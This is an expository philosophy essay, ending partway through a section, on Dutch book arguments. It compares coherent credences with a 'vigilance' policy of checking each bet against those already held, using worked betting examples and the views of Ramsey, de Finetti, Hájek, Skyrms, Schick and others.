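# Coherence or vigilance: how agents with limited minds can avoid bets that are sure to lose

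## Credences, bets and sure losses

A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look acceptable to the person taking them but together lose money whatever happens. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned it in passing in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti developed it in 1937. Philosophers have since used it to argue that degrees of belief ought to obey the laws of probability, because someone whose beliefs break those laws will find every bet in some Dutch book acceptable.

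Lehman (1955), in *On confirmation and rational betting*, reported that professional bookmakers called a losing book of this kind a "dutch book". Hájek, in the handbook chapter *Dutch Book Arguments*, found little agreement on where they got the term. He also points out that the argument reverses the roles of the racetrack. At the racetrack, the bookmaker posts the odds and the customers choose their bets, whereas in the argument the customer's beliefs set the odds and the bookmaker, or bookie, chooses which bets to make at them.

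People can protect themselves against a Dutch book by making their beliefs obey the laws of probability, or by leaving their beliefs alone and checking each new bet against the bets they already hold. The choice matters a good deal to anyone with limited memory or limited time to think, though it might hardly matter to someone with a perfect memory and unlimited time.

### Degrees of belief as prices

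A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, given as a number from 0 to 1. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, Pettigrew (2020) gives two examples. He is 70% confident that it will rain tomorrow, a credence of 0.7, and 0.001% confident that his lottery ticket will win, a credence of 0.00001.

A bet on a proposition works like a ticket that pays a fixed amount, called the stake, if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false. The price of the bet is what the buyer pays for the ticket. The agent is whoever holds the credences and decides on the bets. An agent that pays $4 for a ticket with a $10 stake ends up $6 ahead if the proposition is true and $4 behind if it is false. The seller's gains and losses are the reverse, so selling a ticket amounts to betting against the proposition. All the bets an agent currently holds make up its portfolio, which in any given case pays the sum of what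 those bets pay.

A pricing rule connects credences to bets. As *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) formulates it, an agent with credence q in a proposition should value a ticket with stake S at q × S. If the agent has credence 0.5 in heads, a $1 ticket on heads is worth 50 cents to it. The agent will buy the ticket for less, sell it for more, and be indifferent between buying and selling at exactly 50 cents.

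This rule is an idealisation, and philosophers dispute it. Hájek notes that someone who needs a dollar for the bus home may gamble at otherwise unreasonable odds to get it, so the usual examples feature an agent that cares only about money and values each dollar as much as the last. Bradley and Leitgeb argue in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* that even an agent with credence 1/2 should accept a bet at even odds only under certain conditions. *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* (Pettigrew 2018) examines a more recent objection, that an agent should pay whatever price maximises its expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence in it. The two rules agree when the agent's credences obey the laws of probability, but often disagree otherwise. The classic results and the examples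 below use q × S.

### Three laws and a lost dollar

Dutch books test three laws of probability:

- No credence is less than 0.
- A tautology, a proposition that is true by its logical form alone ("it will rain or it will not"), has credence 1.
- If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each. This is the law of additivity.

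Coherent credences obey all three, and incoherent credences break at least one.

Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in a proposition p and 0.6 in its negation, not-p. Additivity requires its credence in "p or not-p" to be 1.2, but the law for tautologies requires it to be 1. The agent can't satisfy both, so it is incoherent whatever its credence in "p or not-p" is.

The philosopher Alexander Pruss uses these credences to show the standard way to build a Dutch book. The bookie offers a ticket for $5.50 that pays $10 if p is true. The agent values it at 0.6 × $10 = $6, so it buys the ticket, expecting to gain 50 cents. The bookie then offers a ticket that pays $10 if p is false, again for $5.50, and the agent buys it for the same reason. The agent has now spent $11 and will get back only $10, because exactly one of the tickets will win.

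| Holding | If p is true | If p is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on p, bought for $5.50 | +$4.50 | −$5.50 |
| Ticket on not-p, bought for $5.50 | −$5.50 | +$4.50 |
| Both tickets | −$1.00 | −$1.00 |

Neither purchase is foolish on its own, and the agent is sure to lose only if it buys both tickets. A perfectly coherent agent with credence 0.6 in p and 0.4 in not-p would also buy the first ticket.

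The same trick works against any agent whose credences violate additivity. Susan Vineberg gives the general construction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. Let A and B be propositions that cannot both be true, and let the agent's credences be a in A, b in B, and c in "A or B". Suppose first that c is less than a + b. The bookie sells the agent a $1 ticket on A for a dollars and a $1 ticket on B for b dollars, then buys a $1 ticket on "A or B" from the agent for c dollars.

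| Case | Agent collects on A and B | Agent pays out on "A or B" | Agent's net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true, B false | $1 | $1 | c − a − b |
| A false, B true | $1 | $1 | c − a − b |
| Both false | $0 | $0 | c − a − b |

In every case, the agent collects as much on the tickets as it pays out, so its net result is the difference in prices, which was fixed when the tickets were traded. With a = 0.3, b = 0.3 and c = 0.5, the agent loses 10 cents for each dollar of stake. If c is greater than a + b, the bookie reverses all three trades and the agent loses c − a − b.

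Pruss's example fits this pattern, with "p or not-p" as the third proposition. An agent that gives this tautology its proper credence of 1 would sell a ticket on it for $10 and have to pay out $10. The agent gains and loses nothing, so the bookie can leave that ticket out. The bookie would make $2 by selling the other two tickets at the $6 the agent thinks each is worth, but he makes only $1 because he sells each for 50 cents less.

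Breaking either of the other laws exposes an agent to a sure loss on a single bet. An agent with credence 0.9 in a tautology will sell a ticket for 90 cents that must pay a dollar. An agent with credence −0.1 in a proposition would pay someone 10 cents to take a $1 ticket on it, and might then have to pay out the dollar too. Exploiting a failure of additivity takes several bets, and the argument needs the further assumption of value additivity, the principle that a set of bets is worth the sum of what each bet is worth on its own.

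### The theorem and its converse

The Dutch book theorem covers all of these constructions. For any incoherent credences, there is a set of bets, at the prices those credences fix, that loses in every possible case. A paper on language models, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), contains a compact definition of such a set. Take propositions H₁ to Hₙ with credences q₁ to qₙ, and let s₁ to sₙ be the stakes, positive where the agent buys a ticket and negative where it sells one. In a possible case θ, the agent's total payoff is

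Π(θ) = s₁(t₁ − q₁) + … + sₙ(tₙ − qₙ),

where each t is 1 if the corresponding proposition is true in that case and 0 if it is false. A Dutch book exists if some choice of stakes makes Π(θ) negative for every θ. Multiplying all the stakes by a hundred multiplies the loss by a hundred, so the existence of a book reveals nothing about how badly incoherent the credences are.

On its own, the theorem would be a poor reason to be coherent, since coherent agents might face sure losses too. Hájek compares this to arguing that we should keep a rule because everyone who breaks it will eventually die, when everyone who keeps it will die too. Lehman and, independently, Kemeny (1955), in *Fair bets and inductive probabilities*, proved the converse, that if an agent's prices obey the laws of probability, no set of bets at those prices is sure to lose. The proof is easy using expectations, as *Dutch Book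 Arguments and Consistency* points out. At a coherent agent's own prices, every bet has an average payoff of zero, weighted by the agent's credences, and so does any finite collection of such bets. A collection that lost in every case would have a negative average, so no such collection exists.

Whether the converse holds depends on what counts as a sure loss. Vineberg's example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is the sentence "nothing is both red and green all over". It is necessarily true but not a tautology, so an agent can obey the three laws and still give it a credence below 1. That agent could then bet against it and be certain to lose. One remedy is to strengthen the second law to require credence 1 in every necessary truth, which is much harder for an agent to meet.

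### What the bookie may know

A bookie with inside information can take money from any agent, even one with nothing wrong with its credences. Suppose a coin has landed heads, and the bookie has seen it but the agent has not. The bookie sells the agent a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if the coin landed tails, and keeps the money. This is not a Dutch book, because the bookie would have lost 50 cents on the same sale if the coin had landed tails.

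The bookie in these arguments knows the agent's prices but, on the usual assumption, knows no more than the agent does about matters that could have turned out either way. He can therefore guarantee himself a profit only if the prices themselves are faulty. He need not be clever, or even hostile. Hájek observes that "a bumbling idiot" could sell the agent the losing set of bets by accident.

Knowledge of logic and mathematics is a less clear case. Someone who has not heard that Fermat's last theorem has a proof might give it credence 0.8. If the second law covers every necessary truth, that person is incoherent, and a bookie could buy a $1 ticket on the theorem from them for 80 cents and be sure of a 20-cent profit. But the bookie would need to know more mathematics than they do to know that the profit was certain. Some philosophers conclude that a book made with such extra knowledge does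 not show that the loser is unreasonable. Others, Vineberg reports, answer that whether a set of beliefs is inconsistent does not depend on what anybody knows. A stricter rule is more useful for studying how an agent can protect itself. Under this rule, the bookie knows no more than the agent about anything, including logic. The 0.6/0.6 agent is still exposed to a sure loss, because the bookie needs to know only the agent's two prices.

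### Bets at once and bets over time

In the simplest setting, the bookie offers all the bets at once. Diecidue and Wakker (2002), in *Dutch books*, treat de Finetti's principle this way, as a timeless condition on one individual's preferences, to distinguish it from games in which a bookmaker and a bettor take turns. In a game with turns, a later offer can depend on what has happened since the earlier ones. The bookie might sell some tickets today and plan to make another trade tomorrow only if it rains. Such a plan is a Dutch strategy if it guarantees the bookie a profit whatever happens. It can succeed even against an agent that is coherent on both days, if the agent's credences change in the wrong way overnight.

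The timing of bets matters even when credences don't change. Suppose the bookie sells the agent the ticket on p on Monday and the ticket on not-p on Friday, at the same prices as before. The agent still loses a dollar. But on Friday it sees only one ticket, which it values at $6 and can buy for $5.50, so whether it notices the problem depends on whether it remembers Monday's purchase.

### Two policies for an agent with a limited mind

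A bounded agent, such as any human being, has limited memory, attention, time and computing power. Hájek says that the standard of rationality in the classic argument is an ideal suited to logically omniscient agents, who miss no logical truth, and not to humans. People also forget. In an example of William Talbott's that Vineberg discusses, a woman is almost certain that she ate spaghetti last night, but expects that in a year her credence in it will have fallen to 0.1, which is how often she eats spaghetti. More computing power would not remove every limit, because no mechanical procedure can determine, for every sentence, whether it is a logical truth. The number of possibilities to keep track of also grows quickly, since thirty unrelated propositions can be true or false in more than a billion combinations.

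Pruss thinks there is good reason to believe that real agents have inconsistent probabilities, and asks what such agents should do.

One answer is for the agent to become coherent by revising its credences until they obey the laws of probability. In the running example, it might settle on 0.5 for p and 0.5 for not-p. Each $10 ticket is then worth $5 to it, so it turns down both at $5.50 without recalling any other bet.

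The other answer is vigilance. The agent keeps its credences of 0.6 in both p and not-p, and judges each new bet together with its portfolio. It buys the ticket on p on Monday. When it is offered the ticket on not-p on Friday, it works out that holding both would lose $1 whether p is true or false, and declines. The simplest form of vigilance is a sure-loss veto, under which the agent refuses any bet that would make its portfolio lose in every possible case and otherwise bets as it likes.

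Both agents keep their dollar, but in different ways. The first had to discover that its credences conflicted and then decide how to revise them, since 0.6 and 0.4 would have satisfied the laws of probability just as well as 0.5 and 0.5. The second had to remember a ticket it bought four days earlier and check the new offer against it, and it will have to do the same for every later offer. Which approach should an agent take if it has little capacity for either?

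## Coherence: why consistent credences let each bet be judged alone

An agent with coherent credences can avoid a sure loss without remembering its past bets. As long as its credences stay the same from one offer to the next, it can judge each bet separately and accept the ones that look good. For an agent with a poor memory, this is the strongest practical argument for coherence.

Ramsey wanted a logic of partial belief. De Finetti imagined a person who has to act as a bookmaker, naming a price for each ticket and then buying from or selling to anyone at that price. He treated those prices as the person's probabilities. Neither was concerned with memory, but the mathematics of Dutch books also shows that a coherent agent needs little of it.

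### Why expected values add up

The expected value of a bet is its average net payoff, weighted by the agent's credences. To calculate it, we list the possible cases, w₁ to wₘ, in enough detail that each one settles every proposition on which the agent might bet. Exactly one case is actual. We write c(w) for the agent's credence in case w.

If the agent is coherent, the three laws fix how these numbers fit together. None of them is negative. They sum to 1, because the cases exclude one another and it is a tautology that one of them holds. The agent's credence in any proposition is the sum of its credences in the cases where that proposition is true. A bet with net payoff B(w) in case w then has the expected value

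E(B) = c(w₁)B(w₁) + … + c(wₘ)B(wₘ).

If an agent has credence q in a proposition, buying a ticket on it with stake S at price x has an expected value of qS − x. The agent's pricing rule is to pay no more than qS, so it accepts only bets whose expected value is zero or more. The same holds when it sells.

Suppose the agent accepts n bets on this rule, B₁ to Bₙ. In each case, its portfolio pays the sum of what the bets pay. Since every case has the same weight in all the calculations, the expected values add up too:

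E(B₁ + … + Bₙ) = E(B₁) + … + E(Bₙ) ≥ 0.

As in the proof of the converse theorem, a portfolio that lost in every case would have a negative expected value. This portfolio's expected value isn't negative, so there must be at least one case, to which the agent gives some credence, where it does not lose.

The converse theorem covered only bets at exactly the agent's own prices. This version also covers bets at prices better for the agent, which a bookie has to offer to tempt anyone. It holds regardless of the order of the bets or the time between them.

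The running example shows why an agent with consistent credences can safely forget its earlier bets. An agent with credence 0.6 in p and 0.4 in not-p will pay at most $6 for the $10 ticket on p and at most $4 for the $10 ticket on not-p. The pair therefore costs the agent no more than $10, however the bookie spaces his offers, and it always pays $10. An agent with credence 0.6 in both will pay up to $6 for each ticket, so it might pay as much as $12 for the same pair.

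A coherent agent would make the same choices with a perfect record of its past bets as without one, provided it has the cash to cover its bets. This is because adding a bet to a portfolio changes the portfolio's expected value by exactly the expected value of the bet, whatever else the portfolio contains.

### What the proof assumes

The proof uses one set of weights for all the bets, so the credences have to stay fixed. Suppose an agent has credences of 0.6 in p and 0.4 in not-p on Monday, and the reverse on Friday. It is coherent on both days, but it will buy the ticket on p on Monday and the ticket on not-p on Friday, at $5.50 each, and lose a dollar.

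The proof also assumes that every dollar is worth the same. Hájek describes two bets whose prizes are each too small to pay for a bus ticket but together are enough. Someone who needs the bus should value the second bet more if they already hold the first, so they have to remember whether they do. This assumption matters less for an agent that simply dislikes risk. It turns down some bets that others would take, but the ones it accepts still have an expected monetary value of at least zero, so they cannot add up to a sure loss.

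Placing a bet may also change how likely another bet is to win. In a second example of Hájek's, a man is confident that Labour will win the next election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates him betting on politics. Once he has bet on Labour, he should pay less for a bet on her mood. He can't judge that second bet properly if he has forgotten the first.

Finally, the proof covers only finitely many bets. Hájek reports a puzzle by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Each piece Eve eats makes her better off, but God will expel her from the Garden if she eats infinitely many. Similarly, an infinite set of bets can lose overall even though each bet is good on its own and nothing is wrong with the agent's beliefs. A bounded agent makes only finitely many bets, so it can ignore this exception.

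The other assumptions matter more in practice. If they hold, a coherent agent is safe from sure loss without keeping a record of its bets. But when bets interact, either through their prizes or because placing one affects another, even a coherent agent has a reason to know which bets it already holds.

### A way to save money, or a sign of inconsistency

On the prudential reading of the Dutch book argument, agents should be coherent because it saves them money. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, rejects the crude form of this reading. He points out that no clever bookie both knows his degrees of belief and can compel him to bet, so being open to a Dutch book is not a real practical liability. Even if incoherent beliefs did cause practical trouble, that would not show that they were defective as beliefs. In earlier work, he imagined a Thought Police that tortures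 anyone whose beliefs break the laws of probability. Its victims would have an excellent reason to become coherent, but one unrelated to the quality of their beliefs.

Hájek adds that a bare possibility of loss is a weak reason to do anything. Staying away from Venice removes any possibility of dying painfully there, but few people would cancel a trip for that reason without knowing how likely such a death was. In *Coherence*, Skyrms goes further and argues that someone who only wants to make money might do well to post incoherent odds. In his deliberately absurd example, the only customer is known to respond to incoherent odds by taking the losing side of every trade.

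These objections are strong against the idea that possible losses make a belief irrational, but weaker against the practical advice to have coherent credences. An agent that faces a long series of offers and can't keep track of them still has the reason for coherence that the proof provides. How strong that reason is depends on how often such offers arise.

Skyrms prefers a consistency reading, which he traces to Ramsey. On this reading, the cunning bettor is only a dramatic device, and the sure loss is a symptom of a fault already in the credences. Ramsey wrote that the choices of someone who broke the laws of probability would "depend on the precise form in which the options were offered", which he thought absurd. Skyrms illustrates the fault with a bookie who trades in gold. One contract pays a pound of gold if the horse Stewball wins, a second pays a pound if the horse Molly wins, and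 a third pays a pound if either wins. The bookie values the first two at one ounce each and the third at four ounces. Since only one horse can win, the first two contracts together pay exactly what the third pays, so the bookie has priced the same thing at two ounces and at four. A customer can buy the first two for two ounces, sell him the third for four, and start again with twice as much gold.

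Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, also treats the argument as a dramatization, and calls the underlying fault "divided-mind inconsistency". An agent with this fault values the same thing in two different ways at the same time, and both valuations guide its choices.

If this is right, an agent that refuses the last bet in a Dutch book is still incoherent. The agent with credence 0.6 in both p and not-p can turn down the ticket on not-p on Friday and keep its dollar, but it still values the two tickets at $12 when it considers them separately and at $10 when it notices that exactly one of them will pay.

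Refusing the last bet may also leave the agent with the wrong ticket. The two tickets at $5.50 cannot both be good buys, as proved above, because together they lose money whatever the chances are. Suppose the actual chance of p is 40%. Monday's ticket then loses $1.50 on average, while Friday's would gain 50 cents. An agent that bought Monday's ticket and refuses Friday's avoids the sure loss, but it keeps the bad bet and misses the good one.

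### Is there really one thing with two prices?

The philosopher Frederic Schick replies that being exploitable reveals no fault, because an agent need not accept value additivity. If Schick is right, the gold bookie has not contradicted himself, because he has a price for each contract alone but has not committed himself to any price for the pair.

Skyrms accepts that the value of two goods together often differs from the sum of their separate values. A bet whose prize is a sow and a boar may be worth more than two separate bets, one for each animal. He therefore measures payoffs in utility, meaning how much the agent values the outcome, so that the numbers already include any such interaction. He thinks the sow and boar no more refute additivity than mixing water and alcohol refutes arithmetic because a quart of each does not make two quarts of liquid.

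That deals with prizes that interact, but Schick could still refuse to add up values when they don't. For readers who remain doubtful, Skyrms has an argument that involves a single bet. It requires a coin that the agent knows to be fair, and a proposition p whose truth matters to the agent only through the bet. The ticket pays $10 if the coin lands heads and p is true, or if the coin lands tails and p is false. The agent with credence 0.6 in both p and not-p can work out its value in two ways:

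| Start from | What the ticket becomes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p is true | A $10 ticket on heads | $5 |
| p is false | A $10 ticket on tails | $5 |
| The coin lands heads | A $10 ticket on p | $6 |
| The coin lands tails | A $10 ticket on not-p | $6 |

If the agent first considers whether p is true, the ticket is worth $5 either way. If it first considers how the coin lands, the ticket is worth $6 either way. The agent therefore has two values for one ticket, even though there is no second bet to refuse and no sure loss. A coherent agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 values the ticket at $5 by both methods, because the coin gives it an even chance of a ticket worth $6 or one worth $4. To avoid having two values, the incoherent agent would have to deny that if something is worth the same amount to it whether or not p is true, or however the coin lands, then it is worth that amount. This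 seems much harder to deny than value additivity.

Hájek has a different doubt, about what counts as the same thing. "Stewball or Molly wins" and the pair of separate propositions are different sentences, even if they lead to the same payoffs. An agent that prices them differently might be contradicting itself, or it might have failed to notice that they are equivalent. He suggests that the difference may not matter for an ideal agent, which should make neither mistake. It does matter for a bounded agent, which may miss an equivalence only because it ran out of time, since some take very long to find.

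Christensen agrees that a Dutch book is a sign of inconsistency, but he objects to locating the inconsistency in the agent's preferences. Ramsey and de Finetti defined degrees of belief by preferences between bets. De Finetti thought that without such a definition the idea of probability would have stayed "at the level of verbal diarrhoea". Christensen replies that an agent with no preferences could still be more confident in P than in "P or Q", and something would surely be wrong with its beliefs. He also finds a tension in the definition. The laws of probability are only worth recommending if people can break them, for example by believing P strongly without having enough confidence in "P or Q". If someone can believe P strongly without having the right further beliefs, they can presumably also do so without having the right preferences.

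His own version keeps the bets but loosens their connection to belief. It has three steps:

1. A degree of belief sanctions certain odds as fair, other things being equal. A credence of 2/3 sanctions staking $200 against $100. The agent may still have good reasons to refuse the bet, such as a dislike of risk.
2. If someone could work out, from the odds alone, a way to exploit them for a sure profit, there is something wrong with the odds.
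3. If a single set of beliefs sanctions all of those odds, there is something wrong with the beliefs.

Christensen does not regard this as a conclusive proof, and says that its steps rest on intuition. Vineberg, according to Hájek, finds the word "sanctions" too vague and argues that attempts to make it precise reintroduce preferences. The argument still helps separate the questions an agent faces. If Christensen is right, even an agent that never bets has a reason to be coherent. Someone who wants only to avoid losing money can accept all of his criticisms and still ask whether coherence is the least demanding way to do it.

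### Sure gains

Hájek also objected, in 2005, that any Dutch book at an agent's own prices becomes a sure gain if the agent sells every ticket it would have bought and buys every ticket it would have sold. The agent with credence 0.6 in both p and not-p regards $6 as a fair price for selling either ticket. If it sells both, it collects $12 and pays out $10. A coherent agent can't make a sure profit from trades at its own prices, because each trade has an expected value of zero. So if the possibility of a sure loss counts against incoherence, the possibility of a sure gain seems to count equally in its favor.

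He repairs the argument by extending it from bets the agent considers exactly fair to all bets it considers fair or favourable. An agent that would pay $6 for a ticket would be even happier to pay $5. The 2018 blog post *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* states the theorem in this form, for an agent that will buy a $1 ticket at any price up to its credence and sell one at any price at or above it.

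| Bets the agent will accept | Agent | Can it face a sure loss? | Can it make a sure gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly fair | Incoherent | Yes | Yes |
| Exactly fair | Coherent | No | No |
| Fair or favourable | Incoherent | Yes | Yes |
| Fair or favourable | Coherent | No | Yes |

The change allows coherent agents sure gains too. An agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 will buy the ticket on p for $5 and the ticket on not-p for $3, and is certain to make $2. It is still safe from sure losses, because the proof covers favourable bets as well as fair ones. Only incoherent agents can be led into a sure loss by bets they find acceptable, so the argument for coherence still holds.

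Incoherent agents can also miss sure gains. Suppose a customer offers to buy both $10 tickets from the agent for $5.50 each. Selling both would bring in $11 and cost $10. The agent with credence 0.6 in both propositions thinks each ticket is worth $6, so it refuses both offers and misses a sure gain of $1. A sure-loss veto would not help, because the agent turns down the bets before the veto applies.

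The coherent agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 sells only the ticket on not-p. It also gives up the certain dollar, but it does so because it expects to make $1.50 from that sale alone. In general, if accepting a whole set of offers would guarantee a gain, a coherent agent that accepts every offer with a positive expected value expects to make at least that much.

### Losses that coherence does not prevent

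A coherent agent can accept bets that might lose and cannot win. If its credence in some proposition is 0, it values a ticket on that proposition at nothing and regards giving one away as fair, but it has to pay if the proposition is true. Abner Shimony showed in 1955 that agents avoid such bets at their own prices only if they reserve certainty for what their evidence logically guarantees. Hájek notes that this is hard to combine with the usual account of learning, on which an agent becomes certain of what it observes. A bounded agent can avoid these bets more easily by refusing any that are merely fair. If every bet it accepts has a positive expected value, its whole portfolio does too, so it must come out ahead in at least one case.

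Coherence does not protect an agent from having the wrong credences. The expected values in the proof use the agent's own credences as weights, and those can be far from the real chances. An agent with credence 0.9 in heads and 0.1 in tails for a fair coin is coherent, but it will buy a $10 ticket on heads for $8.50, expecting to gain 50 cents, and lose $3.50 on average. The incoherent agent with credence 0.6 in both heads and tails loses only $1 a toss if it buys both tickets at $5.50 each.

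Over a hundred tosses, the incoherent agent loses exactly $100 and the coherent one loses $350 on average. The coherent agent avoids a loss only if the coin lands heads at least 85 times, and the chance of that is less than one in a trillion. Hájek makes the same point more starkly by noting that it is better to lose a penny for certain than to have a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars. An agent that starts with credence 0.6 in both heads and tails, and revises them to 0.9 and 0.1, becomes coherent but makes itself worse off.

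## Vigilance: judging each bet with the bets already held

The case for vigilance rests on Frederic Schick's claim, in his 1986 paper "Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps", that agents need not accept value additivity. He held that a Dutch book depends on how an agent values bets in combination as well as on its credences, so an agent can protect itself by changing either one.

### Schick's argument

Take again the agent that Pruss (2014) describes, with credence 0.6 in both p and not-p. It thinks each $10 ticket is worth $6, and the bookie charges $5.50 for each. For this agent, Schick's argument runs as follows:

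1. The agent's credences determine what it will pay for either ticket by itself, which is up to $6.
2. The bookie makes a sure profit only if the agent pays $11 for both tickets. To show that it will, we have to assume value additivity, which makes the pair worth $6 + $6 = $12 to the agent.
3. The agent's credences in p and in not-p do not force it to value the pair this way. It can see that exactly one of the tickets will pay, so it can value the pair at $10.
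4. Once the agent holds one ticket, it should ask how much the other would add. In general, the worth of A given B is the worth of A and B together, minus the worth of B.
5. Given the ticket on p, the ticket on not-p is therefore worth $10 − $6 = $4. The agent refuses to pay $5.50 for it and avoids the sure loss.

Schick concludes that an agent open to a Dutch book may either revise its credences or keep them and stop adding up the values of its bets. He uses the same reasoning against money pumps, in which an agent pays for a series of trades that leaves it where it started.

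Value additivity, which Hájek calls the "package principle", is easy to overlook because many versions of the Dutch book argument never state it. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* makes it explicit by splitting the first premise into two parts, one about the price of a single bet and one about the price of a book of bets.

Brad Armendt, who defends the Dutch book argument, shows in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* exactly where the assumption comes in. If A and B cannot both be true, the argument needs two equalities:

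worth of a ticket on A + worth of a ticket on B = worth of both tickets together = worth of a ticket on "A or B".

The first equality is value additivity. The second is hard to deny, because the two tickets together pay exactly what the single ticket pays. An agent can accept the second and reject the first, as the agent in the example does when it values the tickets at $6 each and the pair at $10.

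Schick made an exception for single bets. If an agent with credence 0.9 in a tautology sells a ticket on it too cheaply, the package contains no other bet whose value the agent could adjust. In *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, Rabinowicz (2014) adds that this can happen only to an agent that fails to recognise the tautology or does not mind losing money. An agent that recognises the tautology can see that the ticket always pays a dollar and refuse to sell it for less, but then it has little reason to keep its credence at 0.9. Checking the bet against a portfolio won't help an agent that doesn't recognise the tautology, such as someone who has never heard that Fermat's last theorem has been proved.

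### Is the vigilant agent still inconsistent?

Skyrms thinks an agent cannot give up additivity so easily. He derives it from two premises, with payoffs measured in utility. The first is that an arrangement that pays the same amount in every case is worth that amount. The second is that replacing a bet in a combination with something the agent values equally does not change the combination's worth.

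If dollars measure utility, these premises commit the agent to two different values for its pair of tickets. The pair is worth $10 to the agent by the first premise, because the pair always pays that amount, and $12 by the second, because the agent values each ticket at $6.

Schick has to reject the second premise. Skyrms finds it hard to see how anyone could, because payoffs in utility can combine only by adding. A defender of vigilance might answer that a ticket on p differs from $6 in cash for someone who already holds a ticket on not-p. The ticket on p pays exactly when the other ticket does not, so it turns a gamble into a certainty, while the cash leaves the gamble as it was. That is true, but it is not clear why it should matter to an agent that is indifferent to risk.

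Rabinowicz objects to a stronger charge that Skyrms made in 1980, that anyone open to a Dutch book must be logically confused. Rabinowicz thinks an agent can find nothing wrong with any of the bets and still regard the package as bad, without making a logical mistake. The worth of goods in combination often differs from the sum of their separate worths. For example, a knife is more useful than a fork, but two knives are not more useful than a knife and a fork. The philosopher G. E. Moore made a similar claim about things that are valuable for their own sake, which he called the principle of organic unities.

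The comparison with cutlery is imperfect. A knife and fork are useful together because of how people use them, whereas the tickets pay the same amounts whoever holds them and whatever else they hold. Rabinowicz grants that the value of a bet differs in kind from both usefulness and value for its own sake. He claims only that this value does not obviously have to be additive. That is enough to answer the charge of logical confusion, since the agent never judges the pair to be worth $12. But it does not answer Skyrms's argument about a single ticket that pays on a combination of p and a coin toss, where the agent reaches two values without combining any bets.

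Armendt's defence of additivity starts from another bus-fare case. Someone with $2 needs $1 for the bus home but would rather take a $6 cab. They would risk $1 to win $6 if a fair die lands on 6, or make the same bet on 5, but not both, because if they lost both they would have to walk home.

Armendt first restates the payoffs to include everything the person cares about, including the cab ride and the walk. He then asks why anyone would still value two bets at less than the sum of their separate values. The most natural reason is that two losses together seem more than twice as bad as one. But anyone who thinks so should already have objected to doubling the stake on a single bet, and so should have rejected the earlier assumption that an agent's credence fixes the same odds for large and small stakes. Armendt bases that assumption on the view that how strongly we believe something does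 not depend on how much we have at stake.

Armendt admits that this defence works in only one direction. It doesn't rule out a pair being worth more than the sum of its parts, as when someone pays more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrow ones. He thinks such cases are too uncommon to undermine an argument meant as an illustration.

The defence also fits the agent with two tickets poorly. The pair carries no risk, so that agent values it at $10 because it has worked out what the pair pays, not because it fears combined losses. Armendt could reply that the agent's mind is still divided, because it knows the pair is worth $10 yet prices the halves at $12. Vineberg, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that this reading presumes that values are additive, since the prices of the halves conflict with the price of the pair only if they are supposed to add up to it.

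In *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz tries to avoid the problem by imagining, for any incoherent agent, a second agent with the same credences that cares only about the transaction in front of it. The second agent tries to make as much money as it can on each deal, but it accepts every bet in the Dutch book and is certain to lose money. Schwarz finds no fault in its desires or its way of choosing, so he blames its credences. If those credences are irrational, he argues, they must be irrational in the first agent too.

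Schwarz is not entirely happy with this argument, because the second agent does not care about its total wealth, so it is less clear that the sure loss counts as a failure by its own standards. An agent that did care would make a better example, but he would then have to explain why it accepts all the bets, and he knows of no explanation that works for violations of additivity. A vigilant agent, for example, cares about its total wealth and turns down the last bet.

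The strongest of these criticisms is the single-ticket argument, which suggests that vigilance leaves a real inconsistency in place. But none of the criticisms gives the bookie a way to collect his dollar.

### The sure-loss veto

To apply the sure-loss veto, the agent lists the possible cases and works out what its portfolio pays in each. When the bookie offers a new bet, the agent adds the bet's payoff to the portfolio's in each case and refuses the bet if every total is negative.

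An agent that holds the ticket on p therefore refuses the ticket on not-p, which would take both totals to −$1.

The veto keeps the agent's portfolio from becoming a Dutch book, however incoherent the agent is. The agent starts with no bets and so no loss. Each bet it accepts leaves at least one case in which the portfolio does not lose, and each refusal leaves the portfolio unchanged. The agent therefore never holds a portfolio that loses in every case.

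An agent can run this check without consulting its credences. In *Against Conditionalization*, Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos (1988) point out that someone who stakes $2 to win $1 on heads, and does the same on tails, will lose a dollar whatever they believe about the coin. In the paper's view, deductive logic explains why anyone who would rather not lose should refuse such a pair, and the laws of probability aren't needed.

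The agent does need the right to refuse bets. A veto is useless in a forced betting situation, where the agent must post odds and an opponent chooses the size of each bet and which side the agent takes. Even then, the agent may not need to change its beliefs. Bacchus and colleagues note that someone who thinks a coin has a 0.4 chance of landing heads can still offer even money on both sides. An agent with credence 0.6 in both p and not-p could likewise keep those incoherent credences and post coherent prices of $5 for each ticket.

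The veto is cruder than Schick's formula because it considers what the agent paid for its earlier bets. If the agent bought the ticket on p for $3, the veto allows it to buy the ticket on not-p for $5.50, since it would have paid $8.50 for a pair that pays $10. The agent is then certain to make $1.50, but by its own estimate the first ticket alone would have earned it $3 on average, so the second purchase halves its expected profit. Under Schick's formula, the second ticket adds only $4 to the value of what the agent already holds, whatever the first one cost, so the agent refuses to pay $5.50 for it.

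### Whoever sets the order chooses the bet

The veto leaves the agent with whichever ticket the bookie offers first, the one on p or the one on not-p. The order of the offers therefore determines which side the agent bets on, even though its credences and the prices are the same in both cases. Ramsey called it absurd for a choice to depend in this way on how someone presents the options.

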